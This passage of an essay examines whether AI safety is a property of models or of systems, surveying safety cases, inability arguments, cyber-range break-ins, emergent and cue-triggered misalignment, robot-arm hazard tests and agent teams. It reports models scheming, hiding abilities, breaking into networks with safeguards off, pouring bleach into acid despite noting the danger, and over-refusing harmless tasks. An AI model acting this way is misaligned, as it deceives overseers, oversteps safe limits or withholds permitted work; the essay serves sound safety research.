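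Even on this reading, "oxymoron" seems too strong, because a general-purpose component can be a safety element out of context. ZVEI gives the microcontroller as a typical example, and it can run almost any program that fits on it. Its supplier promises only that the chip will execute instructions correctly, and leaves the program to somebody else. A foundation model comes with much of its behaviour already built in, and the obstacle is that nobody has found a comparably narrow promise that would be useful to every buyer.

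Manheim's post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* (2023) discusses the same problem using the example of a metal rod. The manufacturer may not know what the rod will hold up, but can rate it for a certain load, temperature range and length of time, and tests can then show whether it fails. Manheim argued that nobody had specified what would count as failure for language models, so verifying that a model was safe was meaningless. Yet Manheim also called any model released without a verified statement of its safe uses "an unsafe model", drawing a verdict from the lack of a standard much as Dobbe does.

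Readers objected that a rod would be just as strong if no standard existed, and that people can discuss when a grizzly bear is safe without a standard for bears. One reader added that if expert testers tried and failed to make GPT-4 do something dangerous, this was at least some evidence that it was hard to do. Manheim accepted the distinction between what is true and what people know, and suggested a longer title. It was roughly that people can't claim a system is safe in some respect unless they can say what would make it unsafe in that respect.

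The new version is much easier to defend and allows limited claims about a model alone. A developer could claim, for example, that a model does not help untrained people make a nerve agent, and say what test result would refute the claim. Developers have since taken steps in this direction. Google DeepMind's framework names abilities, such as fully automating cyberattacks, that would call for further protection.

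### Dividing the safety case

Under the British defence standard's definition, a safety case must argue that a system is acceptably safe "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". A general model with no chosen application cannot have a safety case in this sense. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which quotes this definition, therefore divides the case into connected arguments about ethics (including who benefits and who bears the risk), the wider system, models trained for a specific purpose, and general-purpose models. An integrator could then use a developer's evidence about a model in an argument about a whole product, much as a carmaker uses a supplier's safety manual.

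One of their examples shows how much a known purpose helps. Researchers trained a model to recommend drug doses for sepsis. Sudden changes in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. The model recommended such a change in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers gave the model information about dose changes and penalised large ones during training, which reduced the figure to 8 per cent. They could do this because they knew the drug, the patients and the size of change to avoid. The developer of a general model would have no reason to target sudden changes in vasopressor doses.

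Habli and colleagues agree with Leveson that a general model cannot cause harm on its own. For example, someone who used one to make a biological weapon would also need hostile intent and the necessary resources. But they consider some behaviours concerning in any context, such as hiding abilities during tests or undermining human oversight. They recommend that developers stop labelling these behaviours safe or unsafe and instead ensure, with high confidence, that their models do not exhibit them. Someone can assess the risk once the context is known.

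This avoids Dobbe's apparent contradiction, because developers can test whether a model hides its abilities without deciding whether the model is safe. It does not explain why they should rule out this behaviour in particular. The obvious reason is that hiding abilities would be dangerous in many different systems, but that is a judgement about safety made without knowing the particular context. McDermid and colleagues make a similar judgement when they compare dangerous capabilities to an aircraft engine that bursts. A burst engine reduces thrust, and its fragments can also cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines, so engineers treat it as a special risk with far-reaching effects.

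Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also think safety cases can be adapted to the most advanced models, but they criticise the versions AI researchers have produced so far. Those versions mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests have not found dangerous behaviour. Aircraft, in contrast, are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because the aircraft did not crash in tests. Anthropic's second thoughts about the exercises it left out of Claude Mythos 5's training support this criticism.

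Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative that covers two dangers. A model could appear to share its developers' goals when it does not, which is called *deceptive alignment*, or it could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers cannot remove all the relevant knowledge from the training data, so they train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, they add further safeguards, and a named person or organisation then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The argument covers decisions during development, controls at release and monitoring afterwards.

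The sketch is an illustration rather than a completed safety case. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that Leveson and other critics have pointed to a lack of robust evidence that safety cases are effective as a form of regulation. Feakins and colleagues also depart from their own description of a safety case as an argument about a given application and operating environment. The main goal of their example is only that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and arguing for that goal would require claims about what the system would do across many applications and environments.

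## The objection that broad capabilities are hazardous in nearly every context

Judging a component dangerous can take less information than judging it safe, as with ransomware. The objection from breadth applies the same reasoning to foundation models. A model that can write attack code or impersonate a client has those abilities in every office and school that uses it. If such abilities are dangerous almost anywhere, the developer can know that the model is hazardous without knowing where it will be used.

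*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) makes a version of this objection. It contrasts AI applications that are dangerous because of a specific deployment with general-purpose models, whose capabilities can pose a threat whatever their intended use. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. It classes a system that evaluates job applicants as high-risk because of its purpose, but has a separate category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

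Even this category depends partly on factors outside the model. The Act's criteria include market impact, which it presumes once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. An identical model with no customers would not meet that criterion. However, Kierans and colleagues say that systemic risks can also arise during training, before any deployment. A defender of the system-safety claim can reply that training and testing are contexts too, since the Claude models that broke into outside systems did so from a test environment with its own connections and instructions.

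### Some contexts, nearly all, or all without safeguards

The objection comes in three strengths:

- A broadly capable model is hazardous in some context.
- It is hazardous in nearly every realistic context.
- It is hazardous in every context unless somebody adds specific safeguards.

A capable model is hazardous in some contexts, but so is a spreadsheet, since an engineer could use one with a wrong formula to design a dam. The claim that foundation models are hazardous in nearly every context matters more, because it would put them in the same class as ransomware, but it is also harder to defend. Suppose a parish clerk uses a model with no tools and no other users to tidy the minutes of a meeting, and reads the result before filing it. It is hard to see how this could lead to a serious loss.

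The claim about safeguards is closer to what engineers already say about dangerous equipment. The Therac-25's raw electron beam needed a turntable, a filter and interlocks before anyone could point it at a patient. But the claim depends on what counts as a safeguard. If the clerk's reading of the minutes and the lack of an internet connection both count, almost any harmless context contains a safeguard, and the claim is nearly trivial. If only purpose-built protections count, such as filters and training to refuse requests, the case of the parish minutes is a counterexample.

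### Capabilities that nobody is using

The clerk's model may still be able to write malicious software. A *latent capability* is one that a model has but is not using in its present setting. It may be well known, or testers may not yet have managed to bring it out.

*What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), by the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin, argues roughly that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". This makes a capability a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that never leaves the cupboard, so the clerk's model can have the capability even if it only ever edits minutes. On this account, a failed test can be ambiguous. A model's refusal to write a virus doesn't show that it can't, because it may not have tried in the relevant sense.

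A model's success also depends on its equipment. The same model solves more problems if the software around it collects many attempts and keeps the best, or gives it a calculator. No model can break into a network without some way of sending commands to it. The ability that a model keeps from one context to the next is therefore conditional. It would send commands that work if it had suitable tools and instructions. Similarly, a key has a disposition to open locks of a certain shape, which is different from the power to open one particular door.

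The objection may still hold if a capability depends on a condition that people can easily meet. Someone who has downloaded a model can connect it to tools in an afternoon, while someone who uses it through a company's website has only the tools the company provides. The context can also supply abilities the model lacks. A model trained on data filtered to remove dangerous knowledge can still use that knowledge if a search tool finds it, so testing the model without the search tool would understate what it could do with one.

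### Measuring breadth

A little arithmetic helps to separate the versions of the objection. What follows is an illustration, and none of its numbers comes from data. Let *m* be a model or program and *c* a context, meaning the rest of the system and its surroundings. Then define:

h(m,c) = 1 if *m* makes a hazardous state reachable in *c*, and 0 if it does not

B(m) = the sum of w(c) × h(m,c) over all contexts

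The weights w(c) add up to 1 and set how much each context counts. A more common context could get a larger weight, for example. B is the weighted share of contexts in which the component makes a hazard reachable. The hazard is still a state of the whole system, so Leveson could accept the definition.

A narrow program controls the cooling water in a chemical plant. A general model in the same plant responds so slowly that a mechanical regulator keeps the water flowing regardless of the model's output.

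| Context | h, narrow program | h, general model | Weight in a consumer market | Weight for a plant supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing text that a clerk checks | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Public chat service | 0 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Agent with access to office files | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Coding agent on the internet | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Cooling control in a chemical plant | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

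With the consumer weights, B is 0.05 for the narrow program and 0.65 for the general model. Both are assessed in the same five contexts, so the difference comes from the components. This counts against the view that calling a component dangerous is meaningless until the system is specified, because an engineer who knows only the range of likely systems can still say that one component makes hazards reachable in more of them.

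With the supplier's weights, however, the narrow program scores 0.90 and the general model 0.05, although neither component has changed. If the general model were also hazardous in the plant, it would be hazardous wherever the narrow program was, and would score at least as high under any weights. Without such overlap, the ranking depends on the analyst's choice of contexts. Someone who says a model is hazardous in "nearly every" context therefore has to say which contexts count and how much.

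B is not a measure of risk either, because it leaves out likelihood and severity. Using the consumer weights, suppose that each year the general model causes a loss in one in a hundred of its hazardous deployments, at an average cost of £2,000. The narrow program causes a loss in only one in a thousand, but the cost is £50 million. The expected annual loss, averaged over all deployments, is:

General model: 0.65 × 0.01 × £2,000 = £13

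Narrow program: 0.05 × 0.001 × £50,000,000 = £2,500

The narrow program has nearly two hundred times the expected loss of the general model, even though the general model has thirteen times the breadth. The share of deployments that are hazardous also leaves out how many deployments there are. If one deployment in ten thousand is hazardous and there are a million of them, a hundred are hazardous, and they all share any fault in the model.

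The worst-case clause in Leveson's definition already covers a range of environments in a similar way. But if the analyst draws the boundary around the running model, the environment includes everyone who might use it, and the worst case includes a thief who steals the parish clerk's password and gets past the model's refusals. The objection then succeeds too easily, because h is 1 almost everywhere.

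Under Leveson's rule, a state that a system needs to be in to do its job doesn't count as a hazard. A capable model has to be switched on to be useful, so the objector can't call being switched on a hazard. They have to name a narrower state that designers could prevent, such as a stranger being able to obtain working attack code, and say how skilled and persistent that stranger is.

### A computer that nobody could misuse

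The best-known reply to this kind of objection comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. Their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* is mainly about misuse, and its central example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, language models could use public information to write persuasive emails tailored to a particular person. But a phishing email may do no more than mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a file. The malicious part is in the file, which the model never processes, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write ordinary ones.

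They made the same argument about disinformation. Someone can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They cited research which found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false information did. On biological weapons, they argued that a would-be attacker would mostly ask about ordinary synthetic biology, so guaranteeing that a model gave no help would require it to refuse all bioengineering requests. They compared trying to build a model that can't be misused to trying to build a computer that nobody could use for bad ends.

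Narayanan and Kapoor allowed a few exceptions. Sexual abuse images of children are wrong to produce regardless of how they are used, and the two put the reproduction of memorised copyrighted material in the same group. They originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but accepted a reader's correction that a model cannot determine whether the subject consented. They added that refusing to generate any nudes is a worthwhile tradeoff for many developers, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

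Their argument is convincing about refusals. The text of a request often doesn't show whether its purpose is harmful, and an attacker can leave out whatever would reveal it. But the objection from breadth is about what a model can do, and a model can be capable of helping with a harmful task even when it cannot identify the task as harmful.

The essay also makes claims about models without naming a context. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, should not try to establish whether a model can be misused, because "the answer is always yes". They wanted it to give early warning instead, for example that a model might become able to automate a whole cyberattack, from gathering personal details on social media to hiding the traces. Such a warning would be about what the model could do, and defenders would need it before they knew which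 organisation an attacker would target.

Companies can also supply some of the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) addresses the same problem, that a request may be harmless or harmful depending on who sends it and why, and proposes giving sensitive answers only to verified users. OpenAI already applies stricter limits on its Astra models to accounts it considers higher-risk. These measures still support Narayanan and Kapoor's practical advice, because the user check happens outside the model and doesn't apply when someone runs a downloaded copy.

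Their estimates of what AI could do date from 2024, when they judged that openly released models added little to the risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities. But their view about where protection belongs has not changed, and a longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), again places the main defences against misuse downstream of the model. Others still hold the more general position. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues in a post summarised by the Center (2026) that people who talk about "AI safety" mistake a component for a system. He advises them to stop waiting for safe AI and build safe systems.

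### Changing the model or changing what surrounds it

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe thought they had made several important points, but argued that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model itself, and at other times on the surrounding system or the deployment. Because choosing between these takes skill, O'Keefe considered it unhelpful to rule out either approach with a blanket statement.

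O'Keefe's claim is modest, and Narayanan and Kapoor nearly concede it when they accept that developers can reasonably train a model to refuse requests for nudes. They also said that red teaming and training models to behave were not useless. O'Keefe's claim addresses the practical reading of the system-safety claim, which is about where engineers should work. It does not establish that hazards belong to models, since a carmaker can prevent a crash by changing the brakes without believing that the danger was in the brakes alone. But O'Keefe's claim does count against anyone who infers from "safety depends on context" that "there is no point in changing the model".

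The choice between model and system is also less clear-cut than it seems. *Position* (2026), a paper about limiting what models can do, separates three layers of control. Developers can select the training data, alter the model by further training or editing its internal workings, or put guardrails around its inputs, outputs and actions. Each layer fails in its own way, and the paper recommends combining them. For example, developers who filter the data may also have to restrict what the model can search for.

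These layers complicate the claim that a model is hazardous unless somebody adds safeguards. Training a model to refuse requests produces a different model, which replaces *m* in the notation above, while adding an external filter changes *c*. A developer who says that "the model" is dangerous without safeguards might mean the version before refusal training or the version it sells, and these could have very different values of B.

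### The laptop and what the model adds

An ordinary laptop would also score high on B. A fraudster can use it to write phishing emails, a thief can use it to attack a bank, and a careless employee in almost any office can lose a client's confidential plans with it. If breadth alone made a component hazardous, laptops would be among the most hazardous products ever sold. Few people believe this, so the objection needs more than breadth.

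One obvious fix is to compare each context with and without the component. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a similar comparison to assess *marginal risk*, the additional risk from releasing a model beyond what existing models and other technology already create. Working with a larger group, they found that the marginal risk of open models was low for automated vulnerability detection but substantial for intimate images made without consent. Such a difference between uses is to be expected if the surroundings matter.

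The comparison has to use risk as well as h. A gang that can already write phishing emails by hand makes a hazardous state reachable without any model, so h is 1 with or without the model and the difference is 0. But suppose, again with invented figures, that the gang writes 100 tailored emails a day by hand and 10,000 with a model, and that one in a thousand succeeds. The model raises the number of victims from one every ten days to ten a day. People would have good reason to object to the model even though it created no new kind of hazard.

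If a developer compares each new model with the last one, every release may look acceptable while the total risk grows. Ten releases that each raise a risk by 10 per cent multiply it by about 2.6. Comparing with competitors' models has a similar weakness, since two companies could each say that their model adds little because the other's is already on the market. A fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do before either model existed, would show how much risk the two models have added in total.

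A laptop and a foundation model also differ in what else is needed to cause harm. Someone who uses a laptop to break into computer networks needs skill that the laptop doesn't supply. A sufficiently capable model supplies much of the knowledge and can carry out the attack itself. The scarcity of people with this skill has been one of the main limits on the number of attackers, and such a model would remove it. Whether current models are this capable is a factual question, and some of the best evidence comes from cybersecurity.

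### Breaking into a company network

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. The institute estimates that the whole attack would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average.

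Eight months later, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) described a much harder test. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. They had modelled likely threats to the network and reviewed its design for security, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in every run they completed, by routes the designers had not planned. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

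The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so it warns that the results do not describe the models as the public can use them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news article, adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

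The comparison between models is the most useful part of this test for the objection from breadth. The institute tested three models against the same network. A laptop connected to Zero Energy produced a break-in when either Astra model ran the attack, but not when GPT-5.6 Sol did. That difference comes from the models, just as the two values of B came from the two components. So the test also answers the complaint that a general model is no more dangerous than a general computer, at least for this kind of attack and with the safeguards off.

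The Zero Energy test provides much less evidence about how many contexts are hazardous, because it covered only one network. The network also had no defenders, which is a serious omission because security staff might have noticed the intrusion within five hours and cut it off. The test also did not compare the models with skilled human attackers working against the same network for the same money. It therefore shows that the models have a dangerous capability but does not measure the marginal risk of releasing them.

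The safeguards that the institute switched off also make a difference, though an imperfect one. On OpenAI's own tests, which use prompts designed to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disallowed cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. If an attacker could try ten times and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success against Astra would be:

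1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

The real figure could be lower, because OpenAI monitors accounts and similar attempts tend to fail together. A whole attack may also need hundreds of requests, and the model could refuse any of them. On the other hand, an attacker who found a reliable trick could keep using it until OpenAI noticed. These safeguards are partly in the model and partly in the deployment context, and someone who stole the weights would escape the monitoring.

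This evidence supports a narrower claim than "hazardous in nearly every context". Some models now make serious break-ins possible wherever a stranger can direct them, give them tools and get past their safeguards, and the target is poorly defended. This claim does not cover the parish clerk or most offices. But an analyst can establish it without knowing which company the stranger will attack, which the strongest statements of the system-safety claim rule out. Narayanan and Kapoor asked red teams for this sort of early warning, and they could accept the claim while still holding that most of the defences belong elsewhere.

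### Arguing that a model is too weak to do harm

Developers sometimes use the same reasoning in reverse. In an *inability argument*, they claim that a model is safe enough because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for a model that anyone with a free online account could use. The goal is for the yearly chance of the model causing an event with a thousand or more deaths to be below one in ten million. The developer would argue that the model falls short of every capability that could lead to such an event. Since users keep finding better ways to prompt and equip a model, the sketch includes a margin for a year of such improvements, after which the developer needs a new safety case.

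These arguments are ambitious because they cover nearly every context at once. Buhl and colleagues say explicitly that a safety case for an advanced model does not have to concern one use, and that its context will often be open-ended use by many people. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

Causing the harm requires ability *A* in **every** realistic context

The model lacks *A*

So the model cannot cause the harm in **any** realistic context

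If the argument works, h is 0 in every context for that kind of harm, so B is 0 whatever weights the analyst chooses. Nobody has to list the contexts, because the model lacks something the harm would require in all of them. By the same reasoning, a calculator poses no risk of hacking computers. This is the closest anyone has come to showing that a model is safe on its own, and a strict defender of the system-safety claim should object to it as much as to the claim that a model is dangerous on its own.

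However, the premise about what harm requires is still about contexts, and it is often the weak point. In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro concerning *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm this way: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and *situational awareness*, an understanding of its own circumstances. Tests on simplified tasks suggested that the model did not have enough of both, and the argument requires only that it lack one.

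*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises DeepMind for arguing clearly and publishing its tests, but finds it unclear exactly what system the argument covers. DeepMind had not said whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and guardrails. The argument applied to "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who run Search, Android and Gmail. It also did not define severe harm, so the six reviewers had to supply their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

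The reviewers then looked for severe harm that had involved no stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after installing faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The reviewers thought the important factors were access to a privileged route and the failure of ordinary controls.

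Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, so only the CrowdStrike case clearly counts. DeepMind could also answer that both incidents were accidents, while its argument was about a model working against its developers. But the reviewers have a good point about permissions. A model that can send an update to millions of machines needs less skill to do severe damage than one that can only talk to a researcher, and if it is misaligned, it might need to act only once. Whether a model is "unable" to cause harm therefore depends partly on what people give it access to, much as system-safety engineers would expect.

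The reviewers also raised the problem that developers are trying to remove the inability such a safety case relies on, because situational awareness and some of the skills that make up stealth also make a model more useful. They recommended that the safety case state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

Anthropic relies on a mixture of arguments. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins with the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also makes claims about how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether Anthropic's safeguards would contain the harm. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that the models have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that capabilities change suddenly as models grow.

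METR reviewed this section in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic claimed. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

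If that is right, the main protection was a property of the models, which is a problem for the view that safety is never a model property. Anthropic's ordinary work will also erode that protection. In November, with much more access to the company's data, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the danger that AI will speed up AI research. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

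Buhl and colleagues expected inability arguments to stop working as models improved. For much more capable models, they suggested that developers argue either that effective safeguards are in place or that the model will not use its dangerous capabilities to cause catastrophic harm. The first argument requires a description of the deployment context. The second argument requires evidence about the model's propensities, and test results help only if the model behaves in much the same way in deployment.

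## Whether unsafe behaviour stays with the model when the setting changes

A developer who argues that a powerful model will not use its dangerous capabilities is making a claim about the model's *propensity*, which is what it tends to do in a given range of situations. Its capability is what it can do when somebody directs and equips it. An accountant may know how to embezzle money and never do it. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), models with similar capabilities can differ in propensities such as aversion to risk, and these differences predictably affect how well they perform tasks. Propensities also need a different kind of scale from capabilities, because a model can be too cautious as well as too reckless. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses a scale from −3 to +3 and gives each test item an acceptable interval on it rather than a single level of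 difficulty.

If danger comes only from the interaction between a model and its surroundings, the same model should behave safely in some settings and unsafely in others, and its record in one setting should be a poor guide to the next. If the model itself has dangerous tendencies, they should appear across very different settings. Either result would bear on the evidential reading of the system-safety claim, that nobody can judge safety by examining the software alone. It would not settle how to use the word "hazard", since even a model with dangerous tendencies needs a setting in which to act on them.

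Psychologists have had a similar debate about people. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Some philosophers and psychologists concluded that character explains less of people's behaviour than most of us think. Critics questioned the experiments or redefined character traits to include sensitivity to particular situations. The evidence about language models points towards a similar redefinition.

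### Emergent misalignment

An experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025 provides evidence that bad behaviour can stay with a model when the setting changes. They *fine-tuned* language models, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. In the examples, users asked for help with programming and the assistant gave them insecure code without warning them. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recall in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way.

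The experimenters asked both groups of models the same questions, so the difference in the answers must have come from the models. An engineer could compare two valves the same way, by putting them in the same pipe.

Later work has reproduced the effect in other models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download, on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Such rates depend partly on the scoring. Researchers usually have another model grade each answer, discard answers that score too low on coherence, and count the rest as misaligned if they fall below some alignment score. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that moving either cut-off changes the reported rate.

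In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the misalignment was broad but also uneven across questions. The model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions would get bad answers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once. This effect depended on a superficial feature of the training texts, and when the researchers evened it out, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A tendency found in one version of a model can therefore be absent from the next.

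Emergent misalignment is an artificial case, because researchers deliberately trained the models on bad examples. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models as their developers had released them, using 904 scenarios that covered honesty, manipulation, resistance to attack and other kinds of behaviour. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, passed 90 per cent of them, and the worst, Mistral Large 3, passed 43 per cent. Models that did well on one kind of behaviour tended to do well on the others, with self-preservation as the main exception. Another Claude model graded the responses, but its scores correlated strongly (0.84) with those of human raters, and the researchers found negligible bias towards Claude models.

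This looks like a general tendency of the models, though the scenarios varied the incentive to behave unsafely much more than the kind of setting. All of them were conversations, some with simulated tools.

### Bad behaviour that needs a cue

Dubiński's team, which included some of the people who had discovered emergent misalignment, tried several ways of preventing it, such as mixing the bad examples with good ones or training the model on good examples afterwards. The models then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but many still gave them when the question contained something resembling the bad examples.

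| Training | Cue in the test | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% normal recipes | Boredom on a fishing trip rather than a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o: 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | Instruction to format answers like code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1: the same mixture | The same | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | The same | Near 0% | 0.41% |
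| GPT-4.1: insecure code that users requested for teaching | A note that the answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The GPT-4.1 model in the third row was the same program in both tests, but adding a harmless formatting instruction raised its share of bad answers from almost none to nearly half. Someone who locates danger in interaction would expect this. But a GPT-4o model without the bad training gave no misaligned answers when given the same instruction, so the behaviour needed both the training and the cue. The model has a conditional tendency, which testers will miss if they never supply the condition.

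A remedy can weaken the tendency in one setting and strengthen it in another. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life. The model then gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used the format of the training examples. The researchers repeated the training with an added instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when roleplaying, which was meant to account for the odd answers. This mostly worked when the test left out the instruction. When the test included it, the model nearly always answered Hitler. In some of the models, an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also made the Hitler answers return.

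### From chat to a robot arm

Developers increasingly use language models to act as well as talk. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers to questions give researchers little basis for inferring how an agent built on that model will act. One reason is that an agent receives much longer and more complicated inputs.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested this directly by giving six models the same eleven tasks in six settings. In the simplest setting, the model read a description of a scene and said what a robot should do. In the most realistic, it used camera images to control a simulated robot arm, one command at a time. Every instruction sounded harmless, but something in the scene made it dangerous to follow. For example, one task was to put items in a fridge, and the items included a Salmonella culture that did not belong there. If the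 model declined, a scripted operator pressed it up to three times without adding information about the danger.

Over 3,920 runs of the hazardous tasks, the models did the dangerous thing 14 per cent of the time in chat and 47 per cent of the time with the simulated arm. The rate rose in all eleven tasks, but the whole increase came from the three *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2 to 80 per cent, Kimi K3 from 12 to 80, and Qwen3.8-27B from 42 to 90. The three closed models showed no measurable increase. The two GPT models stayed at or below 10 per cent in every setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11 and 31.

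So a chat test would have put DeepSeek's model in the same class as the GPT models, which was badly wrong for robots. The test would have been a reasonable guide to the GPT models, which never gave in to the operator in 1,131 runs, although their caution also led them to leave between 19 and 28 per cent of the harmless control tasks unfinished.

In 73 per cent of the unsafe runs, the models mentioned the danger before acting. DeepSeek's model, about to pour bleach into hydrochloric acid, noted that this would release chlorine gas but decided to pour first and mention the gas in its report. In Leveson's terms, it chose the wrong action despite having the right process model.

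Eleven tasks is a small sample, and the settings differed in more than the presence of a robot. Alt intended every setting to provide the same information, but in one task the wording of a sensor log was ambiguous. The robot had to pick up a mug that was only a picture on a monitor. In the log, the mug was "on the screen", which most models took to mean that a real mug was standing on top of the monitor. Models made this mistake in 50 of 60 runs with the log and in none of the 60 runs in the simplest chat setting. Some of the apparent effect of controlling a robot may therefore come from the wording of the scene description.

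### Teams of agents

A setting can also change because more copies of the same model are present. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, all running on the same model. In the team, one agent managed the project and divided the work among eight programmers. The study repeated the comparison with five Claude models.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. The test set had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. Catching 95 per cent of the cases meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, and discharging the other 73 cost $500 each, so the average was at least $1,445.

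Teams caught fewer sepsis cases than single agents did. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 points lower with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behaviour alone, or even in a team on one task, would not have predicted how its teams did on the other.

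Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which everyone leaves a problem to somebody else. Each programmer handled its own module, and often no agent ran the finished program on real data. The researchers recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Averaged over the five models, the single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than the team. Adjusting for those three behaviours cut the difference to 4 points, so they accounted for 84 per cent of it. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Another Claude model labelled the behaviours, and it knew how each run had ended, although it had to quote evidence for every label.

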